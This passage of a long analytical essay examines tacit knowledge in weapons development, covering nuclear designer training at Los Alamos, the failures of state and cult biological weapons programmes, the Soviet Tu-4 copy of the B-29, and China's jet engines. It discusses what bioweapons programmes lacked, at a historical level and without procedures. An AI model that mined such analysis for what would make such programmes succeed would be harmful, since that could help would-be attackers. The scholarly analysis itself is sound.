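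Apprenticeship looked more promising. In the late 1990s senior designers at Los Alamos created a two-year classified course called TITANS, in which new designers wrote a thesis and defended it before experienced ones. The lecturers mixed physics with stories about failed tests and about designers who had rescued difficult ideas. One young physicist on the course, who was also working closely with two respected senior designers, was learning what he called the "lore to doing things."

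The course depended on people wanting to join. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found that several of the people he interviewed at Livermore thought stewardship was boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara found little of this boredom among the designers she observed at Los Alamos. She concluded that the weapons laboratories were remarkably healthy nearly 15 years after the last test, and that MacKenzie and Spinardi had paid too little attention to the sense of mission that kept people in the work. She thought the laboratories would find new ways to train experts as long as governments wanted nuclear weapons.

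Her fieldwork is good evidence that Los Alamos could still recruit designers and pass on its traditions, but it cannot show that the new designers' judgement is sound. A senior designer told her that nuclear tests had once certified the experts, and asked who would certify them now, or their replacements. On the TITANS course, other designers did the certifying. But the pause in testing that began in 1958 had shown that confidence inside a laboratory can be misplaced.

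## What money and documents did not supply to biological weapons programmes

Iraq's shortage of fissile material left the skill of its bomb designers untested. Biological weapons should be a better test of the effect of missing skill, because the equipment and starting materials have civilian uses and are much easier to get. Many officials concluded from this that the weapons were easy to make. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found that none of six influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity used the term "tacit knowledge".

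The record of actual programmes doesn't fit the official view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that gathering information and expertise had never been enough, and that results also depended on how a programme organised and managed its people. She and a colleague had interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Her 2014 book of the same title gives these rough figures for five programmes, the last of which belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult.

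| Programme | Years | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 | $35 billion | Several weapons based on long-known agents, but only exploratory work on genetically engineered ones |
| United States | 27 | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 | over $80 million in the last five years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
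| South Africa | 12 | over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 | about $10 million | No working weapon |

The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much on biological weapons as the United States. Yet according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite starting 20 years earlier.

### How a programme learns, and what stops it

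Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation starts with the living organisms these weapons depend on, which vary and react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Skill with one organism is therefore of limited use with another. A programme that fails with one organism and switches to another has to start learning again, although its managers may expect the second to be easier.

Civilian expertise doesn't carry over easily either. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. They spent their first five years learning weapons work, even though experienced people from another Soviet facility were training them. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades to feel that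 they knew enough, even though the programme could recruit from the country's best universities. These are recollections from long afterwards.

No individual can learn all the tacit knowledge a biological weapons programme needs, because research, production and testing require different specialists. A problem in production may also send the work back to the researchers. Teams that solve such problems together build up what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, which no member holds completely. Unlike Collins's collective tacit knowledge, it belongs to a particular group of colleagues and can disappear when they separate. A laboratory's routines also fit its own equipment, suppliers and conditions, so even the same people may have to relearn some of the work after a move.

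Secrecy interferes with this learning. Managers who fear discovery compartmentalise the work, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that somebody in the next building has solved the same problem. They also prefer loyal recruits, who are not always competent. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the programme's facilities because he was loyal to its director. If leaders punish failure, their staff will hide it. Soviet, Iraqi and Aum personnel all reported false results, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

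Skilled people can forget how much skill they have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and he finally admitted it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. She was steering the conversations, so the scientists' revised answers are not independent evidence for her theory. But their initial confidence is a good reason not to rely on experts' quick estimates of what a beginner could do.

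### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union's move of its anthrax work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, comes closest to a deliberate transfer of know-how. A military institute in the Russian city of Sverdlovsk did the work until 1979, when an accident there released anthrax and killed people nearby. The authorities then cut back the work there and continued it at the new plant in Stepnogorsk.

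The Stepnogorsk plant had nearly everything a recipient could want. It inherited the institute's earlier research and was supported by a government spending heavily on the programme. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the plant, *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, core specialists and equipment moved there from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987. By 1988 the plant had developed the deadliest version of the agent the Soviet Union ever had. Western experts estimated that the plant could have made 300 tonnes in ten months, but it never went into full production.

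On these dates, the plant needed about four years even with both the equipment and the people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has written that Stepnogorsk completed the production process earlier, in the early 1980s, but her book puts the first large-scale tests of the weapon in the late 1980s, which fits the NTI chronology better.

The interval at Stepnogorsk includes more than the time it takes to pass on a skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Sverdlovsk agent was still under development in 1979, so the staff at Stepnogorsk had to finish developing it as well as copy it. They were also setting up a new plant. The final result came a year after the last specialists arrived, which suggests that the specialists mattered, but we don't know how the plant would have done without them.

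In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science and technology, examined a former production facility in Kazakhstan. She concluded that making a militarily useful weapon took more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", and that it also required skills the facility's workers had built up through experience.

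After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about where its bioweapons scientists would go. In 1992 CIA director Robert Gates told Congress he was particularly concerned about weapons scientists whose skills had no civilian counterpart. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons.

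The United States paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research at their old institutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but her interviews changed her mind about some of the institutes. Where the important knowledge belonged to teams, the grants kept those teams together and their skills in use, often on the same organisms as before. If she is right, splitting up a team may erode its skill more than keeping track of each member would.

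### Iraq

Iraq's biological programme had about a hundred people, a fair amount of money and the same published science as everyone else. It also started with some competent scientists, but the government soon replaced many of them with people it considered politically reliable. Those with real expertise were often in the wrong field, including one who was a cancer specialist.

After 20 years Iraq had bombs, but they would have destroyed most of the biological agent they carried. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about combining specialities, since growing an organism and designing a weapon that can spread it alive are different jobs. Iraqi staff had reason to conceal such a failure, because political interference in the programme was often violent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also blames interruptions to the work, secrecy and poor organisation, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.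 Iraq's experience is good evidence that money, equipment and scientific papers are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the programme failed for lack of tacit knowledge, because the government had got rid of people with ordinary, teachable scientific training.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult better known for releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had a biological programme. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, examines that programme. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study draws on extensive interviews with key members of the cult, including some on death row.

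The cult could read whatever scientists had published, and it had more money and stability than most terrorist groups, but it lacked experienced people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes its staff as novices, with a general education but no practical expertise, although the head of the biological work had some background in the field. They failed at every stage. When the cult moved the work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security, it lost some of the little skill they had built up.

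The cult made the chemical weapon it used on the subway under the same leader and with the same need for secrecy, so secrecy and bad leadership cannot fully explain why it failed with biological weapons. When the study came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). But the chemist still needs training, and the cult may simply have had better chemists than biologists.

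The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy biological weapons were to make was disinformation meant to lure terrorist groups into wasting their time.

### A published method that others could not repeat

Scientists who work openly and legally have similar trouble with published methods. Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, discusses a 2002 experiment in which American virologists made a virus from materials they could buy. Their article caused alarm because readers assumed that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that the work depended on a practised sense of when one preparation was ready. People without that sense failed even with the written protocol and free access to the materials. A visiting researcher from Belgium learned to do it in about a year beside the original team, but could not repeat it at home.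 The team suspected some difference in local conditions, so the visitor may have had the skill but lacked something else, perhaps something that a measurement would have revealed.

### Poor management and the definition of success

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's critics mostly accept that biological weapons are hard to make, but they question how much her cases prove. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four reviews of her book and her reply. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she described. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists room to avoid interference from Moscow, whereas Iraq's programme was too small for scientists to avoid interference.

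She replied that Soviet scientists had little autonomy because the KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every facility. Some able directors worked around them, but their advances did not spread to other institutes. She also pointed out that South Africa's programme was free of political control, and that its director used this freedom to enrich himself.

Poor management is part of her theory, so pointing to it does not refute her, but it does make the barrier look less permanent. If Iraq failed because it promoted loyalists, a government that promoted good scientists might succeed. Her best answer is that secrecy constantly pushes a programme towards bad organisation, which is plausible. Still, the American programme did not have to hide from inspectors, and it too was poorly coordinated, with about a dozen agencies involved in its decisions.

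A bigger weakness is that she uses at least seven factors, from management style to location, to explain five programmes. With so many factors and so few cases, some combination will fit almost any outcome. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table comparing all the programmes on each factor. She answered that a table might oversimplify the complex interactions between them. She may be right, but if the interactions are that complex, her cases cannot show how much of any failure came from missing skill.

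Hymans also complained that she never made clear in the book what counted as success. She replied by pointing to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard she counts the Soviet and American programmes as successes, even though their armed forces were dissatisfied. The definition excludes the salmonella attack by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious leader in Oregon, because they intended only local contamination. South Africa's programme counts as a failure, although Hymans notes that death squads made extensive use of the assassination weapons it had been asked to develop. Her argument therefore applies to weapons of mass destruction and gives much less reassurance about small attacks. Even for large attacks, Hymans found it worrying that the Sverdlovsk accident might have killed tens of thousands of people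 if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

Aum's bad choices and police attention weaken the case less. Aum chose work for which it had no qualified people, but a group that cannot judge its own competence lacks a kind of knowledge. Fear of the police helps explain the damaging move from Tokyo, but not six years of failure in a group that, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, had a stable environment and was run more like a state than most terrorist groups.

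### Skills that are now for sale

All five programmes ended decades ago, and since then companies have built some of the skills into kits, machines and services. Marris and colleagues quote an article describing synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If synthetic biology does remove the need for tacit knowledge, the history of Stepnogorsk will be a poor basis for predicting how future programmes will fare.

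Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, treat this prediction of "de-skilling" as one of several myths in the field. Vogel cites a bacterial genome that the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2008 as evidence that such work still needs know-how and teamwork. The project took ten researchers several years and the help of three specialist companies. It is also evidence that a laboratory can buy part of the know-how from a company.

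Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about kits. Their users run into new problems and ask one another for help online, and a solution that works in one laboratory often fails in the next. But those exchanges also put into writing the kind of detail that once passed only between colleagues. And a machine that still needs a competent user may need a less skilled one than before. The machines that copy DNA, Dennis's example, considerably reduced the skill required.

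This is the most serious objection to using these cases to judge the present. It weakens claims about individual laboratory tasks and about how many years a programme must take. It weakens the point about teams less, because a kit helps with one task, and people working on several tasks still have to coordinate. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models lower the barrier further.

### Programmes that nobody knows about

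Historians can study only the programmes that came to light. Inspectors examined Iraq's after a war, and police arrested Aum's members. A competent programme that kept its secret would not be in the sample. The Soviet Union ran an enormous illegal programme for about two decades after it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so a state can clearly hide a large one.

This objection is stronger for states than for terrorists. A government might secretly keep a working weapon in storage, whereas a terrorist group would probably want to use one, and an attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss. There are also likely to be unknown failures, since a small group that tried for a year and gave up might leave no trace. Counting those would strengthen Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case. The small number of known terrorist programmes is weak evidence either way. Philip Egert, another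 of the reviewers, pointed out that a group that wanted to kill many people soon could do so more cheaply with explosives, in which case it would never find out how hard the biology was.

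## Aircraft and jet engines copied from captured or purchased examples

Scientists repeating a published method may not know what the result should look like at each stage. Soviet aircraft designers had an easier start in 1945 because they had three working examples of the American bomber they wanted to copy, and their own version was flying within about two years. This is the best-known success of reverse engineering, which means working out how to make something by taking apart and measuring an example. China has had much more trouble with jet engines, although it could also buy and dismantle examples.

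### The Tu-4

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. The programme cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme of military aid to allies, but received none. On 29 July 1944, a damaged B-29 named *Ramp Tramp* made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed there later and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union secretly let the crews leave through Iran but kept the aircraft.

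On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29, which became the Tu-4. He gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, a designer he had once imprisoned, and cancelled the bomber Tupolev was already working on. Much of what historians know about the project comes from Leonid Kerber, an aircraft radio specialist who worked with Tupolev. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, which draws on Kerber's account, Tupolev at first thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy and believed his own design could surpass it.

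Tupolev's engineers took one of the three aircraft apart in a Moscow hangar, kept another on the ground as a reference, and continued to fly the third, *Ramp Tramp*, for tests and training. Stalin ordered them to dismantle the bomber in the reverse of Boeing's assembly sequence. They numbered, measured, weighed and photographed every part, marked where the wiring and hydraulic lines had run, and analysed what each piece was made of. A design team then took responsibility for reproducing each part.

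The aircraft had about 105,000 parts. A thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and the project involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations. For each part on order, a dispatcher filled out four cards: one for Tupolev, two for the ministries involved and one for the manufacturer. Officials who missed a deadline had to explain themselves to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, spending roughly a year on design and another on production.

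The first Tu-4 left the factory in Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just under 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing took about 25 months to get from the US Army's order for prototypes in August 1940 to the B-29's first flight, so the copy took almost as long to get into the air as the original. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, since Boeing flew its first aircraft before it had designed many of the key systems, whereas the first Tu-4 came off a production line. Soviet industry also had much more to learn, and copying did not spare it that work.

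### Inches and millimetres

The standard aluminium skin of the B-29 was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres. Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and could not roll sheet to that thickness. Using the nearest available sheet sounds like an easy answer, but small differences matter in a thin panel. Its weight rises in proportion to its thickness *t*, while its stiffness against bending rises with the cube:

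$$\text{weight} \propto t \qquad\qquad \text{stiffness} \propto t^3$$

A 1.5-millimetre sheet would be about 16 per cent less stiff than the American one, while a 1.8-millimetre sheet would be 46 per cent stiffer but 13 per cent heavier, a serious increase over the whole surface of a bomber.

Tupolev's engineers calculated how strong each part of their B-29 copy had to be and chose a thickness to suit, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. They kept the finished aircraft within about one per cent of the B-29's weight. This took more understanding than tracing a shape, because measuring a panel gave them its thickness but not the load Boeing expected it to bear.

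Stalin's insistence on an exact copy made sense because changing one part can force changes to its neighbours, so someone who doesn't know why a part has its shape is safest leaving it alone. Repeating the old purification process exactly would have protected the makers of Fogbank in a similar way. Exact copying fails when the copier lacks the same materials, and he then has to find out the reasons for the design.

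Tupolev's staff copied some details for no engineering reason, including a repair patch in the fuselage and the interior paint. Kerber explained that this protected the team from a charge of disobeying Stalin, though Westerners later joked about it as mindless imitation.

### What the Soviet engineers did not copy

The Soviet team used an engine designed by Arkadiy Shvetsov instead of copying the B-29's. He already had a suitable one because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and developed their own versions. His engine was nominally a little more powerful than the original, though the early production engines overheated and their propellers often failed. Soviet cannon replaced the American machine guns. Soviet industry could not make the large tyres, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus.

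The gun-aiming system was the hardest part of the B-29 that Soviet engineers managed to reproduce. Gunners sat under clear domes and controlled turrets elsewhere on the aircraft through electrical circuits and an analogue computer. Western observers thought Soviet industry could not copy this system, and Tupolev was amazed when his colleagues succeeded.

The first Soviet copies of the B-29 were unreliable. Landing gear jammed, propellers ran out of control and de-icing equipment failed. One test pilot had an engine fire so serious that he ordered his crew to jump, and nine of the 11 had jumped before the fire died out and he landed safely. The American engines had caught fire too, as Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, told an audience in Washington. Soviet engineers eventually solved the overheating, and the bomber became fully operational in 1948 and 1949. The Soviet Union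 built about 850.

The Soviet recipients had several complete aircraft, some manuals found on board and other technical material from Soviet intelligence, but no help from Boeing's staff. The gaps were mostly in their own factories, which lacked the right metal sheet, plastics, electronics and quality control. Closing them took two to four years and an enormous effort by an industry that had built large bombers in the 1930s and tens of thousands of smaller aircraft during the war. This is strong evidence that an experienced industry can copy a complex machine without meeting its makers, but it is little help in judging what a less experienced one could do.

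The Tu-4 had a short career as a weapon. One dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, but the aircraft could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, and jets soon made it obsolete. The industrial benefits lasted longer. Suppliers all over the country had learned to make new materials and equipment to a higher standard, and Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's way of managing suppliers in the Soviet space programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the copy with launching the Soviet Union into a leading role in air and space power, which is too much to attribute to one aircraft. Smithsonian magazine more cautiously concludes that Soviet aviation remained technologically inferior but had a better base to build on.

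### The Rolls-Royce Nene

In 1946 the British government, hoping for trade and better relations, agreed to sell the Soviet Union two of the best jet engines in production, the Rolls-Royce Nene and the smaller Derwent. The engine designer Vladimir Klimov and the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan went to Britain with the Soviet delegation. Accounts differ on how many Nenes the Soviet Union bought, from about 25 to 40, and on how much technical information Rolls-Royce supplied with them.

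The first MiG-15 fighter flew on 30 December 1947 with an imported Nene engine. Soviet factories were producing their copy, the RD-45, during 1948, about two years after Britain decided to sell the engine. Klimov then enlarged parts of the engine to get more thrust, and the resulting VK-1 powered later MiG-15s. By November 1950 MiG-15s were fighting American aircraft over Korea.

The American company Pratt & Whitney took out a licence for the Nene in 1947, which came with drawings and advice, and had its own version ready in late 1948. The Soviet factories had no equivalent partnership but did not take much longer.

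The Nene was a good engine to copy because it compressed air with one large wheel that flung the air outwards. Such a wheel is much easier to make than the rows of small, precisely shaped blades in most later engines. Soviet engineers knew these wheels from the superchargers of piston engines, and they had already put captured German jet engines into production.

The turbine was harder to copy. Its blades spin in the hot gas behind the combustion chambers, and Rolls-Royce made them from a nickel alloy called Nimonic 80. According to a popular story, for which there is little evidence, a Soviet visitor to the Rolls-Royce factory wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings from the floor. The shavings would have added little to what Soviet chemists could learn by cutting up a blade they already owned. They still needed to know how to process the alloy so that the blades lasted.

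### What a finished turbine blade does not show

Turbine blades have since become far harder to make. In a modern fighter engine, they work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because cooler air flows through passages inside them and out of small holes, and because a coating shields the surface. Manufacturers grow many of these blades as a single crystal, since the boundaries between crystals are weak points at high temperature.

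A well-equipped laboratory can measure the shape of such a blade, map its internal passages with X-rays, find the orientation of its crystal and determine the main ingredients of its alloy. Engineers also know from the blade that a part of this kind can survive, and they can compare their own blades with it.

The alloy's heat treatment is harder to recover. After casting a blade, the manufacturer heats it to dissolve tiny particles in the metal, cools it at a controlled rate and heats it again so that the particles re-form at the right size. Engineers can see the particles under a microscope, but several combinations of time and temperature can leave a similar pattern. If the blade comes from a used engine, months of heat have also altered the pattern. Engineers can narrow down the possibilities, but then they have to make and test blades.

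The cost of a small error can be large. Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, a process known as creep, until it breaks. Engineers often estimate the time to failure with a rule that treats the following quantity as constant for a given alloy and load:

$$T\,(20 + \log_{10} t)$$

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *t* is the life in hours. Suppose that a blade lasts 1,000 hours at 1,000°C. At 1,020°C the rule gives about 440 hours. A cooling hole that is slightly too narrow could easily make that much difference to part of a blade. Mauro Gilli included variations in the diameter of cooling holes, and impurities in the casting of blades, in a list of tiny mistakes with potentially catastrophic results when he spoke to Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*.

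The owner of an engine cannot work out the casting yield, the proportion of castings good enough to use, from its blades, because the engine contains only castings that passed. To get 70 blades for one row, a factory has to cast about 78 if 90 per cent pass, but 350 if only 20 per cent pass. Factories with these two yields could deliver identical engines, but only the first might be able to make them cheaply enough to equip an air force.

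The inspection rules are missing for a similar reason. An inspector may accept a crystal that tilts slightly from the ideal direction, or a pore below a certain size. Someone with only a few accepted blades cannot tell what the limits are. He may set them so loosely that engines fail, or so tightly that he throws away good blades. One of the TEA laser builders made a similar mistake to the second, wasting months trying to machine electrodes more precisely than the laser needed.

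Nor can a few examples show how reliable a blade has to be. In a row of 70 blades, where each has the same small chance *p* of failing and any failure disables the engine, the chance of engine failure is

$$1-(1-p)^{70} \approx 70p$$

To keep the chance of any blade in an engine failing below one in a thousand, each blade's chance of failure must be below about one in 70,000. Andrea and Mauro Gilli considered even one in a thousand unacceptable for a single-engine fighter. Measuring one captured engine would not establish such a rate. A manufacturer learns it by making and running thousands of blades and tracing failures back to faults in manufacturing.

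Some of the knowledge needed to make a blade is written in specifications and test records, which a spy could steal. Other parts depend on furnace operators and inspectors who have seen many bad castings. A failed copy is therefore not by itself evidence of tacit knowledge, since most of how a blade was made, written down or not, can't be learned from the blade alone. This matters less for a file of model weights, which a computer can copy exactly without anyone knowing how to make it, than for a metal part that has to be manufactured again.

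### China's engines, from licence to WS-15

China's first jet engine, the WP-5, was a copy of the Soviet VK-1, which descended from the Nene. A factory in Shenyang built the WP-5 in 1956 with Soviet drawings and advisers. After the split with Moscow, China had to look elsewhere for newer technology.

In 1975 China bought a licence for the Rolls-Royce Spey turbofan. The deal included engines, documents and help from Rolls-Royce, which was much more than the Soviet Union had received with the Nene. By about 1980 Chinese workers had assembled engines that passed their tests, but these depended on imported parts. An entirely Chinese version, the WS-9, was not ready until about 2003. Chinese leaders gave the project little money for much of that time, so the difficulty of learning to make the engine explains only part of the nearly 30-year gap.

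| Engine | Starting point | Work began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP-5 | Soviet drawings and advisers | mid-1950s | In production in 1956 |
| WS-9 | British licence for the Spey | 1975 | Assembled from imported parts by about 1980, fully Chinese by about 2003 |
| WS-10 | Chinese project that may have drawn on a Western airliner engine | 1980s | Unreliable at first, standard in new Chinese fighters by about 2021 |
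| WS-15 | Chinese project for the J-20 stealth fighter | 1990s | Explosion in a ground test in 2015, in flight tests by 2023 |

The WS-10 was China's attempt to match the AL-31, the engine of the Russian Su-27 fighter. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) cites reports that the designers may have started from the CFM56, an American-French airliner engine that China bought in the 1980s. China also had plenty of AL-31s to examine, because it had agreed to build 200 Su-27s locally. It stopped after about 100 and switched to its own version, the J-11.

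According to a source that Gilli and Gilli quote, early Chinese engines for the J-11 needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. A fighter that flew 200 hours a year would have needed nearly seven overhauls a year instead of one every two years. An air force with such engines would keep much of its fleet in the workshop, even if the engines produced the right thrust.

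Gilli and Gilli put Chinese spending on an engine for its combat aircraft at some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015, but the money did not quickly solve the problem. The early J-20s used Russian engines, and the first ones in service had an older Chinese model as a stopgap. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display had gone back to Russian engines. An anonymous source said that year that engineers had still not found the main cause of the WS-15's problems.

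The stopgap engine turned out better than this suggested. By 2021 China was displaying J-20s with an improved WS-10 and fitting versions of it to its other new fighters. Pakistan has since bought Chinese J-10 fighters with WS-10s. As of late 2026, about four decades after work on it began, the WS-10 is an established engine.

The WS-15 is meant to let the J-20 supercruise, or cruise faster than sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust. In 2023 a Chinese engine official said that its developers had overcome the problems and could begin series production, and photographs that summer appeared to show a J-20 flying with two WS-15s. That puts the engine well past the failures of 2015 to 2018. Its reliability remains uncertain in late 2026 because outsiders have no figures for its overhaul intervals like those reported for the early WS-10.

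Contact with foreign manufacturers probably helped. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* describes how Western aircraft companies with joint factories in China taught workers about machining tolerances, weld quality and general care in assembly. A purchased engine does not show these things. But the same testimony treats China's trouble with jet engines as a sign that the country still could not build a modern aircraft entirely by itself.

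### The argument that copying has become harder

In 2019, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that complexity had made weapons harder to copy. They were answering international relations scholars who assumed that a rising country can catch up cheaply by copying the leader's weapons. The Gillis thought this had been true before the First World War but no longer was.

Copying has become harder partly because a copier now needs advanced industry. The Soviet Union, for example, learned through a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The necessary knowledge has also become more tacit and is now spread among many more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could explain only a small part of the project.

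To test the theory, they compared two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose speed and large guns made every older one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Yet within three to five years Germany had comparable ships. Its steel industry produced six-inch armour that protected as well as a British firm's eight-inch armour, and its engineers developed a rangefinder that performed about as well as the British one they bought for comparison. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 per cent of British ones.

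The modern case was the J-20, China's response to the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had advantages that Germany lacked. Hackers had taken some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft, and China had obtained the wreckage of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. It also had foreign investment and Russian and Israeli help. China started work on the J-20 in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017, taking about as long as the F-22 had. The Gillis still judged the J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and probably software.

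They also argued that copying had saved China little money. They cited estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and described the difference as a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but these figures give 16 to 30 per cent. More importantly, the estimates are for the price of each aircraft, while copying would be expected mainly to reduce research and development costs.

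### How far complexity explains the difference

The Gillis measure complexity partly by counting components. They give hundreds for a combat aircraft in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The Tu-4 doesn't fit this series well, since Soviet engineers counted 105,000 parts in a bomber from 1944. This may be because bombers are bigger than fighters, or because people count parts differently. Still, the Tu-4 shows that a large number of parts doesn't by itself make a machine impossible to copy.

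Precision and software are better explanations. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the stealth effect, a tolerance that would not have mattered on the Tu-4. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. An engineer can see roughly what an aluminium panel does by measuring it, but cannot work out a flight-control program by measuring the chip that contains it. The F-117 was so unstable that it could not fly without such a program.

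A bigger problem is that Germany and China differed in their starting points as well as in the complexity of what they were copying. Germany was new to building great warships, but it already had one of the world's best steel and chemical industries. China in the 1990s was still building aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country so far behind might have needed 20 years to copy a simpler machine too. The Gillis reply, correctly, that China had far more foreign help and faster economic growth, but neither makes up for starting so far behind.

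Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms manufacturers for decades when it based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16. Yet one scholar quoted by the Gillis judged the F-2 no better than the F-16 and at least twice as expensive, a result that technological backwardness cannot explain. Even the United States would have had trouble building the F-22 again. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, an Air Force study estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion. Much of that would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers, so the estimate reflects the loss of a whole production system and not just of skill.

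### The critics

Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, objected to comparing stealth with the *Dreadnought*. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he pointed out that Britain had mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the same kind of ship earlier but built theirs more slowly. Stealth, by contrast, came from research at the limits of what was known. Farley suggested that precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel to the battleship, and that China seemed to have mastered them better than stealth.

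In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis replied that growing complexity mattered more than the type of innovation. Farley's examples still narrow their claim, because if China can copy guided weapons well, the difficulty of copying depends on the technology as well as the period.

Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis used this point to support their own argument. They wrote that no other country had fielded anything like the F-22, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962 and American engineers had been publishing on stealth since the 1980s. They added that being second may be of little use, because a stealth aircraft has to evade the enemy's radar and small flaws can expose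 it.

That last point is only partly right, as the physics of radar shows. The distance *R* at which a given radar detects an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its radar cross-section *σ*, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

If a stealth aircraft reflects a thousandth as much radar energy as an ordinary fighter, the radar detects it at about 18 per cent of the usual distance. A poor copy that reflects ten times as much as the original would be detected at about 32 per cent. The copy would be at a serious disadvantage against the original, but it could still get about three times as close as an ordinary fighter before being detected.

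The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, and that growing links with commercial industry could make them increasingly "lootable". The Gillis quoted him as an example of the view they opposed. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in *International Security* later in 2019, and the journal printed the Gillis' answer in the same exchange (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*).

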